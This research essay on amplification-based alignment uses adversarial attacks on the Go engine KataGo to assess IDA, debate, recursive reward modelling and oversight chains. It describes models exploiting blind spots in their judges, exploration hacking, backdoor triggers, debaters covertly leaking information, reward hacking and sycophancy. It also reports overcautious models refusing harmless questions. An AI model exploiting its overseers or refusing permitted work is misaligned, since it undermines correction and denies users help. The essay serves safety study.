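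Go is also zero-sum, so a training opponent always tries to exploit the player's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls robustness to adversaries "the key design objective" in such a game, whereas in other settings it is one aim among many. Tseng and colleagues add that a Go attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves. Both features should have made KataGo harder to exploit than a general question-answering model, so this difference also counts against IDA.

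Agents of similar strength also differ in robustness in at least one other competitive game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) studied two card-game agents that were closely matched head to head but 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. The paper attributes this gap to search. The learner was trained only once against each agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

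The amplifier is a fixed formula in Go and a person in IDA. MCTS spends its visits wherever the PUCT rule directs them, including on positions that the network misjudges. A person who delegates questions, or a model that imitates such a person, has reason to avoid questions that the helper is likely to get wrong. For this reason, FAR.AI rates IDA based on imitation as less exposed than ordinary reinforcement learning. A human in charge of the engine might also have caught KataGo's mistake, but she would have had to examine the ring while KataGo was still confident of winning, and Christiano designed IDA for questions that are much harder to check than a Go board. FAR.AI also points out that a model which knows its own weaknesses is well placed to exploit them, and that one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

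KataGo's flaws come from learning, while security amplification targets weaknesses that a model inherits from its human overseer, so the Go results don't test that proposal. They are more relevant to distillation. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on strong players' games, and it misjudged rings even though strong players know how to capture them. A model that imitates a careful human team could lose some of the team's knowledge in the same way, so IDA could produce a model with flaws that the team doesn't have.

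The attacker had an unusually easy target because it could practise without limit on a frozen engine. An engine in ordinary use may never face an attacker. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness in the roughly three years that people had used KataGo before the attack. The Go results probably overstate the danger for a system that no determined attacker can practise on, but they don't overstate it for a model that anyone can download.

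Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest trying their attack on strong systems in other games and settings.

### What is left of "superhuman"

The attacks also started an argument about whether KataGo is superhuman. Wu told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*, 2024) that strong Go engines are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave, who led the research, said his team had started to call them "typically superhuman". Wang and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's strength address whether it is superhuman on average, since they compare its Elo rating with that of the best human.

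The LessWrong explainer used the second sense in its title. It at first described Go as "unsolved", until readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody has done for Go. One reader also thought it misleading to say humans had beaten the engine, since a program had found the strategy using a lot of computation. The writer replied that if he studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and won with a move it had found, he would still have beaten Carlsen. The reader answered that millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen would make that a borderline case.

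The chess comparison seems to give Pelrine fair credit, since he had to understand the plan and adapt it to new positions. But who gets the credit matters little for safety. A developer who proposes a superhuman model as an overseer will usually rely on ratings or average scores, and these show only that the model is superhuman in Wu's first sense.

### Was the result a surprise?

Gleave recalled that when he began the project, many people told him he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident, and he later wished he had run a survey.

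Gleave had thought it highly likely that weaknesses existed but had no idea how hard they would be to find. After patching the pass attack, his team considered cancelling the training run that later produced the cyclic adversary. They let it continue because they had idle chips, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. The experience made Gleave expect smaller gains in robustness from larger systems than he had before.

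People who found the result obvious were right that a weakness existed, but few people seem to have predicted that an amateur would beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, which is a much stronger prediction than "neural networks have flaws". Others accepted the result but doubted its importance. One forum commenter called it a curiosity at best and expected new training to fix it. Another asked people who held that view for testable predictions. Tseng and colleagues' later attacks amount to such a test, and the networks they attacked were still vulnerable after more than a year of training on rings.

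Researchers outside the team drew different lessons from those attacks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told Scientific American that the attacks were some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models "robustly behave as desired". Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois thought the main lesson was that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build. Casper's phrase could apply to a system that plays badly or to one that has bad aims, but the Go attacks are evidence only of bad play.

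### The inference that survives

KataGo shows that a program far above human level can still have easily exploited weaknesses, even after training against an opponent that was always trying to beat it. Before 2022, it was reasonable to argue that few such weaknesses would remain. This one counterexample refutes the general rule, but it can't show how many other systems break it. For IDA, we can no longer expect each round to preserve security simply because models lose their exploitable flaws as they become more capable.

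The results don't show that any round of training changed what an engine was playing for. If one had, the engine might find a winning move but play a different one, or more search might make it better at steering games towards something other than a win. The closest case in the Go experiments was an attacker, the gift adversary, which learned to stall until the move limit.

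## Which amplification-based alignment proposals are exposed to the same failure?

All the leading proposals rely on a model's judgement at some point, and that judgement can have a blind spot like KataGo's. The harm depends largely on whether training pushes a model to exploit the blind spot. Proposals that reward one model for winning another's approval are the most exposed, because the reward favours outputs that the judging model wrongly approves. Imitation creates much less of this pressure. Debate makes part of the search for flaws useful by having each debater look for errors in the other's arguments, but its guarantees assume that both debaters play close to optimally, which KataGo did not achieve through self-play.

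### Who searches for flaws in whom?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main system, which developers want to align, from the helper models that train or check it. For each type of proposal, FAR.AI subjectively rated the main system's ability and incentive to exploit flaws in the helpers.

| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
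|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as recursive reward modelling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| IDA based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A learned reward is a model that predicts how people would rate an output. Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

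In imitative IDA, the helper is the current model, and the main system is developed from a team of its copies. The incentive to exploit the helper is low because training rewards the new model for matching the team's answers, not for finding answers that fool someone. The coordinator also has reason to avoid questions that the copies would get wrong. The ability to exploit the helper is high because the model has information about its own weaknesses.

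Imitation removes the pressure towards a blind spot, but the coordinator can still avoid only the weaknesses it knows about. KataGo's forecasts gave almost no warning of a capture, so a coordinator that trusted them would have had no reason to avoid rings.

Developers can also have the amplified team score the new model's answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to score higher. The further training described in Christiano's FAQ works partly this way. FAR.AI's table has no separate row for it, but the incentive is the same as with a learned reward, since an answer that fools the team scores as high as a good one. Christiano hopes the team will be too strong for the model to fool. The Go results give reason to doubt this, because the cyclic adversary found the flaw even though it used a far smaller network than KataGo's and played like a novice.

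In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train a model on human feedback, use it to help people evaluate a harder task, train a second model on those evaluations, and so on. For example, a model that checks citations might help a teacher grade history essays. Because the teacher relies on the checker, an essay-writing model trained on those grades can earn reward for essays containing any kind of false citation that the checker misses.

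In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument, which helps the judge, but can also gain by exploiting flaws in the judge. An honest opponent can warn the judge about a misleading argument only if it notices the problem. If both debaters are copies of one network, they may share a blind spot, as the two sides did in KataGo's self-play.

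The main system gets no direct reward for fooling auditing tools. FAR.AI still rates the incentive to fool them as medium, because developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive model that fails one check. They will probably adjust the training and try again, and after enough attempts they may get a model that passes without being any safer.

### From the helper's blind spot to the trained model

Suppose that developers train a model to write programs and use an amplified team to score them. The team judges most programs well, but it approves any program that comes with a very long file of tests, because long test files usually accompanied good programs in its own training. With invented figures, the blind spot could spread like this:

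1. At first, one program in a thousand happens to have a very long test file. The team approves all of these programs and 30% of the others.
2. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded habits more common. Say that each stage of training doubles the odds that the model adds a long test file.
3. After ten stages, half of the programs have one. After 15 stages, 97% do.
4. The approval rate has risen from 30% to nearly 100%, so the developers think that the model has learned to program.
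5. The model joins the next team, and the team's own programs now have the same fault.

A model trained to imitate the original programs would still add a long test file about one time in a thousand. The helper has the same blind spot in both cases, but only reinforcement learning pushes the model toward it.

KataGo's own training falls somewhere in between. The rules of Go decided who won, so KataGo could not earn a reward just by getting a high estimate from its value head. Self-play did not push KataGo towards the flaw, but it did not remove the flaw either. The cyclic adversary is more like the program-writing model, because it was rewarded for beating a frozen KataGo and learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

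Developers can also choose how hard to push. One method that FAR.AI discusses draws N answers from a model trained by imitation and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. In the example, if a program with a long test file always gets the top score, the chance of selecting one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

which is 1.6% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 1,000. Large values of N take too much computation, so FAR.AI suggests training a model to reproduce the selected answers directly. Done once with N = 16, this keeps the fault fairly rare. But sampling and selecting is a form of amplification, and training on the selected answers is distillation. If developers repeat the loop with the same flawed judge, the fault rises from 1.6% after one round to 23% after two and 98% after three.

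### One bad answer in a tree of questions

In IDA, one copy's error can also spread to other copies of the model, which FAR.AI compares to an infection. Suppose a team of copies has to decide whether a new drug is safe. One copy reads a misleading passage in an appendix and reports that the drug passed a liver test when it did not. The copy that requested the report sees only this answer. It tells other copies to assume that the liver is unaffected, and they rely on that assumption in their own work. The error spreads up the tree to the final answer and across to branches where no copy read the appendix.

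The size of the tree makes such accidents likely. If each question leads to five others and the tree is four levels deep, there are 625 questions at the bottom. If one bottom question in 10,000 triggers the blind spot, about 6% of trees contain at least one bad answer. To reach the top, a bad answer must get past four more copies. If each copy independently catches the error half the time, only about 0.4% of final answers are wrong. If every copy has the same blind spot and accepts the error, the full 6% are wrong, and the next model learns from those answers.

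Similarly, in KataGo's search, a wrong estimate of one position enters the average for every position above it in the tree. Accurate estimates elsewhere can outweigh an isolated mistake, but not a mistake that the network makes in nearly every continuation.

### Does an exploitable judge only cost more human feedback?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed FAR.AI's assessment in a 2023 forum discussion with Gleave, which was mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They can repeat this with new ratings as the main model changes.

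Greenblatt argued that RLHF does not need a robust reward model. When the main model finds an output that the reward model wrongly scores highly, people rate that output badly, and the next reward model is trained on their ratings. As long as people are hard to fool, the reward model only has to be accurate on the main model's current outputs. On this view, a weak reward model just means that training needs more human feedback. Greenblatt thought the same applied to debate and recursive oversight. He added that larger models seemed to need less feedback, and that companies already had strong commercial reasons to reduce the amount.

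Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF, and said the discussion had moved him towards Greenblatt's framing. He thought a process that never converged might produce a useless model but probably not a dangerous one. He disagreed about how much work the process would take. He thought the work could grow exponentially if people had to correct most flaws one by one, but might grow only linearly if the reward model generalized correctly from each correction.

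In the earlier example of ring positions with ten features and three possibilities for each, a judge that learned about each possibility separately would need about 30 corrections, while one that had to see every combination would need 59,049.

Gleave also objected that human feedback may run out. Developers use scalable oversight for work that people can't judge, so nobody can supply the correction that Greenblatt relies on. Training a model to do what no human can may also take far more reinforcement learning than drawing out a skill it already has, so developers would have to rely on the reward model for longer between human checks. Gleave suggested a possible solution, in which a model would respond to misleading inputs with "I don't know" and might pass them on for further analysis, since oversight methods already have to handle people who give that answer. He thought this was still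 hard, but perhaps easier than making the model fully robust.

Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about what happens after a mistake. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might create a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might train this part to avoid detection. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this and thought the usual result would be a somewhat less useful model.

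The Go experiments give each of them some support. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the victim needed little computation to learn to resist a known attack, but what it learned didn't generalise well enough to stop the next one, even though the rules of Go provide unlimited feedback. However, those experiments tested whether the victim became robust. Greenblatt's argument requires the model trained against the judge to end up behaving well, which doesn't depend on the judge being robust.

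A different Go experiment could test that directly. Researchers could reward a new engine for reaching positions that KataGo's value head rates highly, and correct the value head with real game results at various intervals. If the new engine learned to play well after a modest number of corrections, and larger networks needed fewer, that would support Greenblatt's view. If it kept moving from one kind of misjudged position to another, that would support Gleave's view. To test the claim about feedback running out, researchers would need tasks whose answers they know but can hide from the human raters, so they could check whether errors collect where the raters can't judge. They could also look for exploits that return after training has apparently removed them.

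### Would the proposed safeguards have caught the ring?

Nobody has tried Christiano's safeguards on KataGo, so any verdict on them has to be inferred from experiments that had other purposes.

Voting among copies would almost certainly fail. Every copy of the network gives the same evaluation of the same position, and the random variation in KataGo's search is too small for it to detect the danger reliably. A panel of different engines would do better against the original adversary, which rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. But both engines also misjudge rings, so an adversary trained against the whole panel might find a ring that most of its members evaluate wrongly.

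Meta-execution, which keeps any one agent from seeing the whole input, could hide the problem or solve it. If the board is divided into quarters, a large ring becomes four curved walls. Each wall runs off the edge of its quarter and seems to connect to friendly stones beyond, so agents who judge the quarters separately have little chance of seeing that the group is in danger.

Dividing the task by stones would work better than dividing it by geometry. One agent could ask for a list of every stone in the group and every empty point next to it, with duplicates removed. This gives the right number of liberties for a ring as well as for a straight line, avoiding the double counting that Wu suspected. The agent doesn't need to know that rings are special, but it does need to ask for a careful count of a group that the network rates as safe, and a team with limited time can't do this everywhere.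 Even a correct count might not settle whether the group can escape or capture something, which may take many moves of reading.

#### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training is Christiano's proposal for failures that developers can't reproduce in training. The adversary only has to describe a kind of input on which the model would behave badly, which Christiano calls a pseudo-input, rather than find an actual one. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. One of his examples is a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. The adversary couldn't supply the factors during training, but it could describe an input that contains them, and an overseer could then examine what the model would do.

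Christiano required that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without too much difficulty, and that the adversary be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" isn't, because it assumes the bad behaviour and no model could avoid it. In Hubinger's version, the penalty depends on how likely the description is to fit something the model will meet in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does.

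For KataGo, a useful description would have been "a position in which a large group of the engine's stones forms a ring". This is short and easy to understand, but apparently nobody thought of it until an adversary had used hundreds of GPU-days to find such positions. The overseer would also have had to recognise that KataGo was wrong about them, and if the overseer were KataGo with more search, it would often have made the same mistake. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so an estimate based on past use would have made the penalty small, even though the rings became common once someone set out to create them.

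Tseng and colleagues suggested a version that alters the victim's internal activations and doesn't need a description in words. An adversary might expose the misjudgement by altering the few channels that respond strongly when a ring closes, even if nobody knew what a ring was. Researchers would still need a way to tell that the resulting evaluation was wrong.

Christiano meant relaxed adversarial training to rule out unacceptable behaviour, however, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts honest mistakes, such as losing a ring, as acceptable. The Go results therefore don't show that the method fails at its own task. They do show how hard it can be to think of the right description, and someone searching for deceptive behaviour would have the same difficulty.

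#### Living with vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI expects helpers to remain vulnerable and is most hopeful about fault-tolerant alignment, which means designing training so that a flaw in one helper does limited damage. If a helper only audits the main system, developers should prevent the main system from querying it and keep the audit results out of training. They could also combine several kinds of check, such as adversarial testing and inspection of the network's internals. One model can sometimes fool several similar helpers at once, but checks that work in different ways are harder to fool together, and a single helper that isn't fooled can flag the problem.

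A helper that supplies the reward can't be isolated so completely. For this case, FAR.AI proposes periodically resetting the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the latest helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick. Developers can also compare the new main system with the old one, since a large difference may mean the old one was exploiting a flaw.

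Of these safeguards, resetting fits the Go evidence best. Each victim in the nine-round experiment kept beating the earlier adversaries. But a reset also gives the main system another chance to find a new flaw, and every round in Go produced an adversary that could beat the latest victim at some level of search. The method would work only if the flaws ran out, or became too hard to find, before the developers stopped training.

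### What the guarantees for debate assume

Recent theory of debate deals with a problem called obfuscated arguments. Suppose one debater, Alice, says a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which one, he would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but under older rules she wins because Bob can't point to it.

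In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides the question into subclaims, but Bob now only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then says whether a probability is too high, too low or about right, and chooses a subclaim to divide further. At the end, human judgement settles one small question. Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's estimates, provided she has named its direction correctly.

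If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

The main result concerns an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob replies to it almost as well as possible. If $x$ is a question drawn from the distribution µ, $A(x)$ is Alice's answer and $L(x)$ is the correct one, then

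$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[A(x)=L(x)] > 1-5\epsilon$$

With ε at 1%, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. The guarantee needs Alice to know the answers to all the subclaims in some way of dividing the question. It also needs her argument to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. Both conditions must hold on all but a small share of questions:

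$$\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is. For the claim that most studies support a drug, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 when two-thirds of the studies do. With that value and three levels, the guarantee for typical questions requires each condition to fail on no more than one question in 25,600. If Alice has no stable argument, though, the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe, because Bob can still defeat a false claim.

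The result allows Alice to be wrong on a few questions, and an attacker might choose exactly those. KataGo's flaw is different because the adversary starts from the usual empty board and creates the ring through its own play. The equivalent in debate would be a weakness in Alice's arguments that Bob could reach from almost any question. The equilibrium rules out such a weakness, since a Bob who replied nearly as well as possible would exploit it. But KataGo's self-play opponent was far from the best possible reply to KataGo. It won about half its games, while the cyclic adversary won 97%. The theorem describes the equilibrium that training should reach, but the Go results show that training can stop far short of it.

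Proofs can also contain errors. An earlier version of the paper's main theorem used a mistaken definition of stability, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

#### From an equilibrium to a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what developers would have to show before they relied on such a result. Its example is a research agent in an offline data centre at an AI company. The argument has four parts: training has reached an approximate equilibrium, an agent at that equilibrium answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases, continued training keeps the error rate low in use, and the agent can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

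The Go results bear most directly on the first part. The sketch suggests checking that training has settled by confirming that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. KataGo would probably have passed both checks before 2022. The sketch notes that training might get stuck at a poor solution, and that there is currently no good evidence against this. It focuses mainly on exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. KataGo developed its blind spot without any such intention, because too few games included the capture of a large ring.

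One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to see whether her reward falls. This is nearly what Wang and colleagues did to KataGo, and the test would have revealed the flaw if run for long enough. But the original adversary needed hundreds of GPU-days, so a developer who ran the test for a week on a few GPUs and saw no change would have learned very little.

The sketch also compares debate with Go. A game follows only one path through all the possible moves, but if both players are strong, the result is evidence about the paths they rejected. This inference fails for rings. When two copies of KataGo leave a ring alone, their game provides almost no evidence about whether a different opponent could capture it.

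The sketch also assumes that the judges' random errors should average out in training, so only systematic ones matter. A blind spot is a systematic error. The agent's mistakes may also be unevenly spread. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in each run and 0.1% of all its actions are bad, which is ten per run on average. Even if sabotage needs at least 50 bad actions, an agent with this average could take 1,000 in one run out of 100 and none in the others. The sketch relies on continued training and on resetting the data centre between runs to prevent coordinated errors. If a flaw appeared all at once within a single run, safety would depend much more on how quickly that training responds.

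As a final check, the developers debate each research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five debates would be 1 in 100,000. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the paper passes because of a flaw that every debate shares. The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques.

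A correct verdict may also be insufficient. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied a debater that wins honestly but has a second, hidden aim. In the form of debate they analysed, the debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. The debater can shift each report slightly without losing, and can use the pattern of shifts to reveal information unrelated to the question. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even a judge with no blind spots would not remove the problem, because the debater can do this while answering correctly. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist across several rounds, which reduces how much the debater can reveal but does not eliminate it. They assume that the debater has a hidden aim and don't show that training would produce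 one.

#### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on an arrangement much like the induction argument for IDA. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They treat each step as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. With Elo ratings $E_G$ for the guard and $E_H$ for the opponent, the guard wins with probability

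$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Every guard has to win, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each guard's chance of winning. Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings to games between language models and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. When the strongest opponent was 400 points above the first guard in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate, where a judge guessing at random would get 50%. For the other three games (finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape), the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

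These estimates are already low, and they don't include attackers trained against a particular guard. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to win, so the ratings describe typical play. The cyclic adversary shows that such ratings can be very poor predictors of the result of a targeted attack.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may depend on one another, which could make errors either compound or shrink. Four guards that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed in 66% of cases if their failures were independent, and in up to 90% if they always failed together. A shared blind spot could therefore make the chain look more reliable in ordinary tests, even though an attacker who found it could defeat every guard. Even without a shared blind spot, if one guard did only as well as KataGo at 4,096 visits did against the cyclic adversary, the whole chain would succeed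 at most 2.7% of the time, however good the other guards were.

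## Has the preservation of safety been tested outside Go?

The preservation of safety has been only partly tested outside Go. Several teams have trained a language model on its own outputs for one or more rounds, then checked whether it still refused harmful requests or still had a trait they had planted in it. Safety fell in some of these experiments, held in others and improved in a few. Most of the tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they measured average behaviour and are weak evidence about security, the property that KataGo lacked.

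### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn through amplify-and-distill training without an outside score. They measured accuracy on five algorithmic tasks but did not report searching for questions that the trained model would get wrong. Such a search would have been fairly easy because a program could check every answer.

Christiano and colleagues said the training questions have to cover every subquestion that comes up while the team works, as well as the questions people care about. This condition looks more demanding after the Go results, because the safety of a large ring was a subquestion that almost never came up for KataGo. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would learn a reward from the team and train the model to maximise it, which brings back the incentive to exploit a judge.

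Richard Möhn planned to test whether an overseer's errors grow or shrink from round to round. With money and advice from Christiano, he took the 2018 code and intended to make the overseer fail on purpose, then measure how often the whole system failed, first with imitation learning and then with reinforcement learning. He wanted to know whether IDA needs a separate remedy, such as voting, for random failures. He ran only initial experiments, with a tiny model on easy tasks, and left alignment research in 2020 with the project unfinished.

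Christiano's arithmetic assumes that a new model reproduces the team's failures at the same rate. But if the team gives random wrong answers to 9.6% of questions, the right answer is still by far the most common one, so a model that always gives its most probable answer might get nearly all of them right. Distillation would then remove chance errors without a vote, but not errors that the team makes every time.

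#### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a different part of Christiano's plan, adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used one language model to continue stories and a second, the classifier, to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. An injury stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors looked for passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier would accept, partly with a tool that suggested wording changes, and the team trained the classifier on those passages.

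Even before the adversarial training, the classifier with a strict threshold let through an injury in only about 0.003% of random cases. Redwood would have needed to label about 30,000 random examples to find one failure, at a cost of roughly $10,000. A contractor using the tool found a failure in 13 minutes, for about $8.

After the adversarial training, finding a failure took 26 minutes with the tool. Without the tool, it took three times as long as it had before the training. The failure rate on random cases barely changed (0.002%, with wide error bars). Christiano had hoped that each round of security amplification would double an attacker's work, and Redwood doubled it once by another method. Nobody knows whether a second campaign would have doubled it again, and the first doubling is probably the easiest.

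Redwood later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The team thought the contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases, and regretted retraining the model only once while the final version of the tools was in use. It also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, the defence worked better against known attacks than new ones, much as in Go.

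The lead author told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He also explained why both measurements matter for a model with bad aims. Such a model could misbehave only after a clear sign that training was over, which adversarial search is meant to catch. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it probably wouldn't do so during training but would over years of use. Only a very low average failure rate rules this out. Redwood's classifier, however, failed because it couldn't interpret some of the sentences correctly, so this was a failure of skill, as in KataGo.

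### Language models trained on their own outputs

Absolute Zero is a method for training language models that, like AlphaGo Zero, needs no human examples. One model both invents and solves programming tasks, and running the code shows whether each solution is right. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) compares four models before and after this training. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and the last column covers 160 requests for malicious code.

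| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Shao and colleagues then ran the training again on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety gradually declined over the run, probably because the reward depended only on the code, so nothing in the training loop would have detected that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

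The results were less uniform for a different loop, in which a computer-using agent builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. The share of risky tasks that the agent carried out unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. But it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues did not rule out chance or other causes of the failures besides self-training. Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the falls in the SALAD-Bench column, which range from 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, because with more than 21,000 prompts each rate has a sampling error of only about 0.3 points. But the comparison can't separate the effect of self-training from that of other kinds of further training, which might erode refusals just as much. Shao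 and colleagues also made each HarmBench request directly, without using the benchmark's attack methods, so it remains unknown how hard the models were to attack before or after self-training.

#### A frozen control

Small safety tests can easily produce false alarms. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training and ran an untrained copy through the same tests. The refusal rate appeared to fall by ten percentage points on ten harmful prompts, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repetitions gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points. This does not rule out declines as large as those Shao and colleagues found on HarmBench.

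The same experiment gives firmer evidence about skills. Xu and colleagues tracked 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty. One form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen steady improvement. But the model could no longer solve 106 problems that it had been able to solve before. In the untrained copy, noise alone accounted for about eight such losses.

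#### Do traits grow over many rounds?

If small changes compound, a slight bad tendency could become a strong one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this happens by giving a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism. They then trained each generation on text written by the previous one. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a trait as amplified if it was at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth generation or later.

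The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In the experiments with free-form documents, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first training set had 24 examples, but with 26 it dropped to almost nothing by the sixth generation. When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up producing little but lucky emojis.

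The exception was preference training, in which the model was trained to prefer its latest outputs to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from the weights of the last, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each generation restarted from the original model.

Restarting seems to have kept the traits in check, since a planted trait can then pass to the next model only through the training data. This is encouraging for versions of IDA that train each new model afresh, but less so for versions that keep updating one model, as KataGo's developers largely do. However, the experiments had no adversary and no amplification step. Each generation learned from ordinary samples of the previous one's writing, without selection for better answers.

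#### What selection does to misbehaviour

Many forms of self-training do select, by training the model on whichever of its answers scores highest. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, worked out when this makes things worse. Let

$$\eta(s) = \Pr(\text{the answer is misaligned} \mid \text{its score is } s)$$

If η rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring of k answers makes a misaligned choice more likely, and the risk grows with k. If η falls with the score, selection makes a misaligned choice less likely.

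Suppose that half of a model's answers score high, and that 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones are flattery. A single answer is flattery 20% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers comes from the high-scoring half with probability 7/8, so it is flattery 27.5% of the time. If the 30% and 10% were swapped, selection would lower the rate from 20% to 12.5%.

Africa and Mani tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) in 80% of runs. In about three-quarters of runs, two methods also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, leads to bad behaviour in general.

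Sycophancy usually got worse. The test was to offer the model a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and see whether it agreed. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani's explanation resembles the arithmetic of voting among copies. Training a model to be consistent tends to remove misbehaviour that appears in only some samples, but it can entrench misbehaviour that appears in every sample. Selection was only part of the cause, since training on the model's own answers without choosing among them accounted for much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. They tested only one round and did not search for worst cases.

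#### When safety is the thing being distilled

Safety can also improve if developers use the loop to train for it. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals of harmful political requests and trained on them. Its rate of unsafe answers to a broader set of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%. A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on most safety tests, so the tests after each round have to measure usefulness too.

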